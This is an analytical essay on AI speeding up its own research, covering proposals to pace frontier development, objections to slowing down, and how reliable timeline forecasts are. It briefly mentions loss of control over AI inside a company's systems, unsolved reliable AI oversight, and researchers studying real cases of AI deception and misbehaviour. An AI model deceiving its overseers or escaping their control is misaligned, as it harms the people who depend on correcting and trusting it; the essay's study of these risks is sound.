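In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that living through rapid progress will probably feel "impressive but manageable", because people get used to new tools quickly and then want more from them. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will become rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He also thinks companies have to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

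Altman's main historical example is how people found new kinds of work after the industrial revolution. That took generations, so it shows that people can adapt but provides little evidence about whether they can do it in a few years. He also describes progress as one smooth exponential curve, which is hard to reconcile with the possibility he raises in the same essay of doing a decade of research in a month.

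Chan and colleagues give more specific reasons why the effects might be less severe. One is that society would have some warning if AI became superhuman in narrow fields first. That warning would be fairly harmless if it came from mathematics, but superhuman hacking could itself do great damage.

Slow physical processes could also help, since experiments, supply chains and regulators would delay new weapons as well as new medicines. These delays would protect less against cyberattacks, persuasion or a loss of control over AI inside a company's own computers, because none of these requires new factories.

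AI might also speed up AI safety work. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. Other research suggests that AI can help groups find common ground, which could shorten political negotiations. However, people would need to trust the AI systems that do the safety research, and Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

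Finally, powerful AI could spread so quickly that nobody gains a decisive advantage. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, lag about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is small at the reference pace, but if progress were 10 times faster and developers of open models still took four months to catch up, it would equal 40 months of progress at the reference pace. Wider access would also help attackers, unless defence has the advantage in the relevant field.

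### Proposals to buy time

Most proposals start with finding out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies use their best systems internally before releasing them, so outsiders could miss the start of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast software efficiency improves and how companies divide spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers. They also want companies to report incidents and explain how they oversee AI that works on research. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that the authors who work at AI companies wrote in a personal capacity.

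Reports would have to be frequent, because at ten times the reference pace, a yearly report would leave readers up to a decade of progress out of date, and a quarterly one up to two and a half years. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research.

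Outside checks matter because companies may understate their own progress. METR compared Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Other proposals would limit the pace of AI progress. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that companies set speed limits in their safety policies and get an outside party's approval before deciding to improve AI rapidly. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much capabilities grow in a given period. Enforcing such a limit would require an agreed measure of capability, which researchers don't have.

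In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down, which is hard for any company or country to do alone because of competition.

Amodei went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face incident should worry every AI company. He proposed three steps:

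1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify that everyone complies.

Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. In 2023 he saw little point in a slowdown, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argues that researchers can now study real examples of deception and misbehaviour. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with the call to slow down, according to The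 Indian Express.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei made the plan more concrete on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let regulators block dangerous models. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. The agency would also set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposed no values for them.

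Anthropic itself adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. It also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the delay let the company move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

A waiting period sets a minimum generation time. The table shows how much it could slow progress if training took no time and each generation had to wait for the one before.

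| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Progress each must bring for a decade in a year | Total wait over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 5 months | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | 20 months | 12 months |
| 90 days | 4 | 30 months | 18 months |

A wait of 60 to 90 days would make a decade of progress in a year much harder, though not impossible, while a 14-day wait would make little difference. The table overstates the delay, because a company could keep using its previous model for research while it waited. The proposed law covers only models that are "much more capable", so a company might also avoid the wait by improving its systems in many small steps.

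OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. Written by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company, it argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, whereas Amodei's waiting period would limit how fast AI develops. This is a more cautious position than Altman took in 2025, when he wanted to make superintelligence as widely available as possible once it was aligned.

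### Objections to slowing down

Some critics think these measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had likened Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after learning of the 14-day wait. He thinks the driver should stop. He assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level, which he considers optimistic. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total, far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. The 60 to 90 days that he wants in law would come much closer.

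Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the proposed law but doubts it would be effective. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could satisfy the rules for risk reports without revealing much, and that evaluators have not received the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised. Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz finds his case weak and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

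Others doubt that companies mean to slow down at all. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, responding to an earlier Anthropic proposal for a brake on development, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk's company SpaceXAI has since backed Amodei's call, and Anthropic has postponed a training run, so Giansiracusa was at least partly wrong about what companies would say and do. But there is still little evidence of a real slowdown. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, which will make up for some of the lost time.

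Competition with China is the most common argument against slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for six months of testing, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. But this would only delay releases, so capabilities inside American companies would keep growing and the public would see even less of them.

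Limits on computing power would directly slow the growth of AI capabilities, but they would also shrink the American lead, though perhaps by less than it seems. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose about three and a half months of progress, roughly half of the present lead. The loss could be larger once AI does most of the research, because the same chips would also run the AI researchers.

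Agreements between competitors to limit their output may also break antitrust law, and Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse powers over AI research, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

An international agreement would have to deal with secret violations, which become more tempting as the possible speed-up grows. At the reference pace, a country that broke the agreement for three months before anyone noticed would gain three months of progress. At 10 times that pace, it would gain 30 months, so inspectors would have to detect a violation within about nine days to keep the gain to three months.

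## How far the forecasts can be trusted

Whether a 60-day wait between AI models would matter depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve, which nobody can measure in advance. Forecasters extend past trends, build mathematical models with partly guessed inputs, or ask people what they expect.

### Extending a trend

The simplest method extends the trend in METR's 50% time horizon. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year about 2,000, so the horizon has to double this many times:

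log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings for a work-month

log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7.0 doublings for a work-year

Multiplying by the doubling times that METR published in January 2026 gives the dates.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | January 2028 | December 2029 |

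The dates in the top and bottom rows are one year apart for a work-month and two years apart for a work-year. The gap grows because an error in the doubling time adds up with every doubling. Even within the middle row, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts a work-year anywhere from March 2028 to April 2029.

An error in the starting point moves every date in a row by the same amount. The starting point of 16 hours is a lower bound set by the limits of METR's tasks, and estimates of shorter horizons are imprecise too. For example, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 2.3 times 16 hours, the dates in the top row would come three and a half months earlier and those in the bottom row almost eight months earlier.

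Another source of error is that METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had only a few attempts and people failed others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain than the trend, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a bias that remains untested.

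Later data haven't yet ruled out any of the rows. In November, the newest models could finish tasks that take about a working week (40 hours). The top row reaches that length in July 2026 and the bottom row at the end of November. METR's latest doubling time, about 3.6 months, falls between those of the top two rows. At that rate, task length would reach a work-month in March 2027 and a work-year in April 2028.

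None of this shows that the trend will last. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It didn't find a levelling-off curve useful, because growth showed no sign of slowing and tiny differences in the data would have produced very different ceilings.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of technologies whose trends changed. Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960, then their speed levelled off at about 500 knots. DNA sequencing, by contrast, improved faster than exponentially for two decades. Wiblin gives a more extreme example from AI. For several months up to May 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. If that rate continued, by early 2028 the company would earn as much as the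 whole world now produces.

Even an accurate forecast of when AI will reach a work-month horizon wouldn't show when it could do a researcher's job. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks two doublings, or six to thirteen months, after it reaches 50%. These would still be self-contained tasks that a program can mark.

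### Models with guessed inputs

To predict a milestone's date from a trend, forecasters have to decide how far the trend must go. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need an 80% time horizon of ten years, but his range started at one month. Ten working years are 120 times as long as one month, a difference of 6.9 doublings. Those doublings would take 1.7 years at 89 days each and 3.7 years at 196 days each, so the guess about the required horizon can move the date more than the choice of trend does.

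In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this a huge weakness of the method. They doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an AI that can replace a company's programmers. They now prefer "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the factor, so that no help counts as zero, and estimate how often the remainder doubles.

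METR's survey figures are an example, though they describe the value of people's work rather than coding speed. The estimated boost rose from 1.3 times to 2 times in a year, so the remainder after subtracting 1 grew from 0.3 to 1, doubling about every seven months. If respondents had exaggerated this remainder twofold in both years, the true values would be 0.15 and 0.5. The doubling time would be the same, and any milestone would arrive only seven months later.

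The error is more serious if the exaggeration changes over time. People can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which experienced programmers thought AI was making them more productive, although it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks.

A forecast can also shift because its model was revised, even when little has changed in the world. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), improvements to the model changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence did. By August 2026 they felt somewhat more confident. Yet within three months, METR's report on Anthropic included a result that was very unlikely under their model.

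In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from that report that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. The group then used several methods to forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI.

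| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending AI's growing contribution per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of work Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending people's own estimates of AI's help | Mid-2028 |

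The dates agree fairly well, but at least three of the methods use data from Anthropic or from METR's report on Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Small additions can also shift the dates in the first row, which moved later when the forecasters required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well.

The 1.7 itself is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR recalculated the growth in Anthropic's scores with different assumptions about how hard the test questions are and got between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, AI alone would have raised the pace to between about 1.1 and 2.5 times the earlier rate, and the low end of that range leaves hardly any acceleration to extrapolate.

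Infobae says progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

### Asking people about acceleration

Few surveys directly address whether AI could speed up its own development. The most relevant is a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting many kinds of events.

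They estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That is an average speed-up factor of 3, much less than the factor of 10 implied by a decade of progress in a year, but it would still be an enormous change. For instance, if effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period, it would have grown a millionfold over the six years, and matching that in two years would require growth of a thousandfold a year.

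| Condition | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Only the superforecasters raised their estimates to 18% under the second condition, although Bengio and colleagues write that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%". The specialists hardly changed their answer. They reacted much more to a different condition, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Under that condition, the specialists thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained very doubtful.

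The prospect of AI beating people at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, since many participants already expected it by 2027. The month-long projects are therefore a more useful test, at least for persuading sceptics. A work-month time horizon wouldn't be enough to pass that test, because the projects are open-ended and AI has to do better than people at them.

There were only eight specialists, so the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, and one person changing their mind could move it a lot. Participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and some seem to have understood the definitions differently. METR says the specialists are not representative of AI experts in general. The pilot also took place before the acceleration at Anthropic, so the 8% and 20% figures are out of date.

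The two groups disagreed even more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a rise in the risk of disasters as bad as COVID-19. For every event, the specialists' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold speed-up, but a gap remained. The specialists generally thought that a threefold speed-up implied AGI and that AGI would transform energy use. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent most of this.

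Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about a broader argument, that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. In each survey, a majority chose "about even chance" or higher when asked how likely the argument is to be broadly correct.

This answer is much more favourable than the pilot's, but the questions are very different. AI Impacts asks people to judge an argument that starts with AI doing nearly all the research, and sets no date by which that has to happen. The pilot's question is whether a speed-up will occur before 2029. Someone who expects automated research to arrive in the 2040s could consistently give the argument a 50% chance of being right and such an early speed-up a 5% chance.

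### Why AGI dates differ by decades

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. The two dates should be close because occupations consist of tasks, but changing the wording moved the answer by 69 years.

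Answers also depend on whether the survey asks for the chance of AGI by a given year or the year by which AGI is, say, 50% likely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the effect of such choices huge and suggests that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI. Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't by itself make someone good at predicting when AGI will arrive.

More recent forecasts mostly concern AI research, which is narrower than AGI.

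| Forecast | What AI can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| METR's *研究笔记*, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | All AI research, better than the best people | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | All AI research, better than the best people | Probably in 2027 |
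| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Nearly everything, better than top experts | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The second row comes from a model that Thomas Kwa built at METR, based on the AI Futures Model but with only eight inputs. Its date is several years later than the AI Futures Project's November forecast, partly because Kwa published the model before anyone had seen METR's report on Anthropic.

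Definitions explain only part of the spread, because the dates also depend on how fast each forecaster expects takeoff to be. The last two rows have very different endpoints, but the forecasters think AI could go from one to the other within months. Someone who expects a slow takeoff could accept their date for automated research and still put AGI decades later.

Forecasting platforms avoid some of the vagueness by stating in advance what would count as AGI. Metaculus, which combines forecasts that anyone can submit, has separate questions for a "weakly general" AI and for a stricter version. The stricter version must also control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car. Its forecast date therefore depends partly on progress in robotics, and a system that automated all AI research wouldn't qualify without that ability. A precise rule makes the forecast easier to score, but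 it may not match what readers mean by AGI.

The combined forecast is also limited by the information participants have. Participants can learn from frequent feedback on elections or interest rates, but they get none on AGI until it arrives. They read the same reports and can all revise their forecasts in the same direction for the same reason, so a thousand forecasts provide far less evidence than a thousand independent ones would.

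The forecasts are harder to compare and check because they depend on conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If companies or governments do, and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters can reasonably say that their condition wasn't met. Critics would then have to show that the AI wouldn't have arrived even without the slowdown.

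Some people who accept the same evidence draw weaker conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the November updates moved in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He points out that small errors in estimating how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the forecast date. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

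### The record so far

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute checked predictions for June 2025 on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Domain experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores AI reached, and superforecasters had underestimated progress even more. No single result is very surprising, and they don't count as three separate failures because the same models improved on all three tests. But in another of the institute's studies, most biosecurity experts had expected AI to reach an important threshold no earlier than 2030, and it did so in early 2025.

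Forecasts that extend trend lines have recently been too slow as well. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues extended a seven-month doubling of the 80% time horizon and projected that AI could complete software projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028 and days by 2030. The next month, METR measured Mythos Preview's time horizon at four hours. The method was reasonable, but the doubling time came from a longer period with slower growth.

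A similar forecast covered tasks that models do without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the time horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The first prediction came true more than a year early, and the second may have too.

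Well-informed people also didn't foresee the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected much of a speed-up, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The forecasts that proved too optimistic were mostly about practical work. A test score shows that AI can do the tasks in the test, but people often take it to mean that AI can do the job. For example, according to METR's research notes, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known coding benchmark's automatic tests.

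Naam makes a similar argument against *AI 2027*. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks at OpenAI that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario predicts, and he thinks the gap is widening. His evidence covers only a few months and depends on which tasks employees chose to delegate, but it comes from the kind of work that matters for automating research.

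*AI 2027* has had a mixed record. Measured progress in 2025 fell behind the scenario's schedule, but by November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of it, if METR's estimates are right. These results are compatible because the scenario makes separate predictions for time horizons, AI's contribution to research and other things, and it can be too fast on one and too slow on another. The speed-up matters most for an intelligence explosion, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to measure.

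Within a year, the dates people expected for AGI moved later and then earlier again. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take another decade to make AI agents work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he called them a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin was then finishing a video about why people had come to expect AGI later, which he describes as possibly the worst-timed thing he has ever published. He had seen no progress on the missing abilities that sceptics considered essential, such as learning continually from experience, but the agents had become reliable enough for people to give them whole projects.

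The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts later and then earlier. Its 2025 scenario put the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027, and its December model pushed the date for full automation of coding later. In August 2026 the project shifted its dates slightly earlier, and in November the whole team moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher up to 2027. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but when two revisions in a year can undo each other, a reader should expect the next one to move the date by a similar amount.

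Evidence about the 2027 forecasts will arrive soon, though it may be hard to interpret. By July 2027, a horizon that started at 16 hours in March 2026 would be about 85 hours with a 196-day doubling time and about 630 hours with an 89-day one. To tell these apart, METR would need tasks that take people between two weeks and four months, and timing one person on a four-month task would take longer than the horizon now takes to double. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but the times for people were estimated rather than measured.
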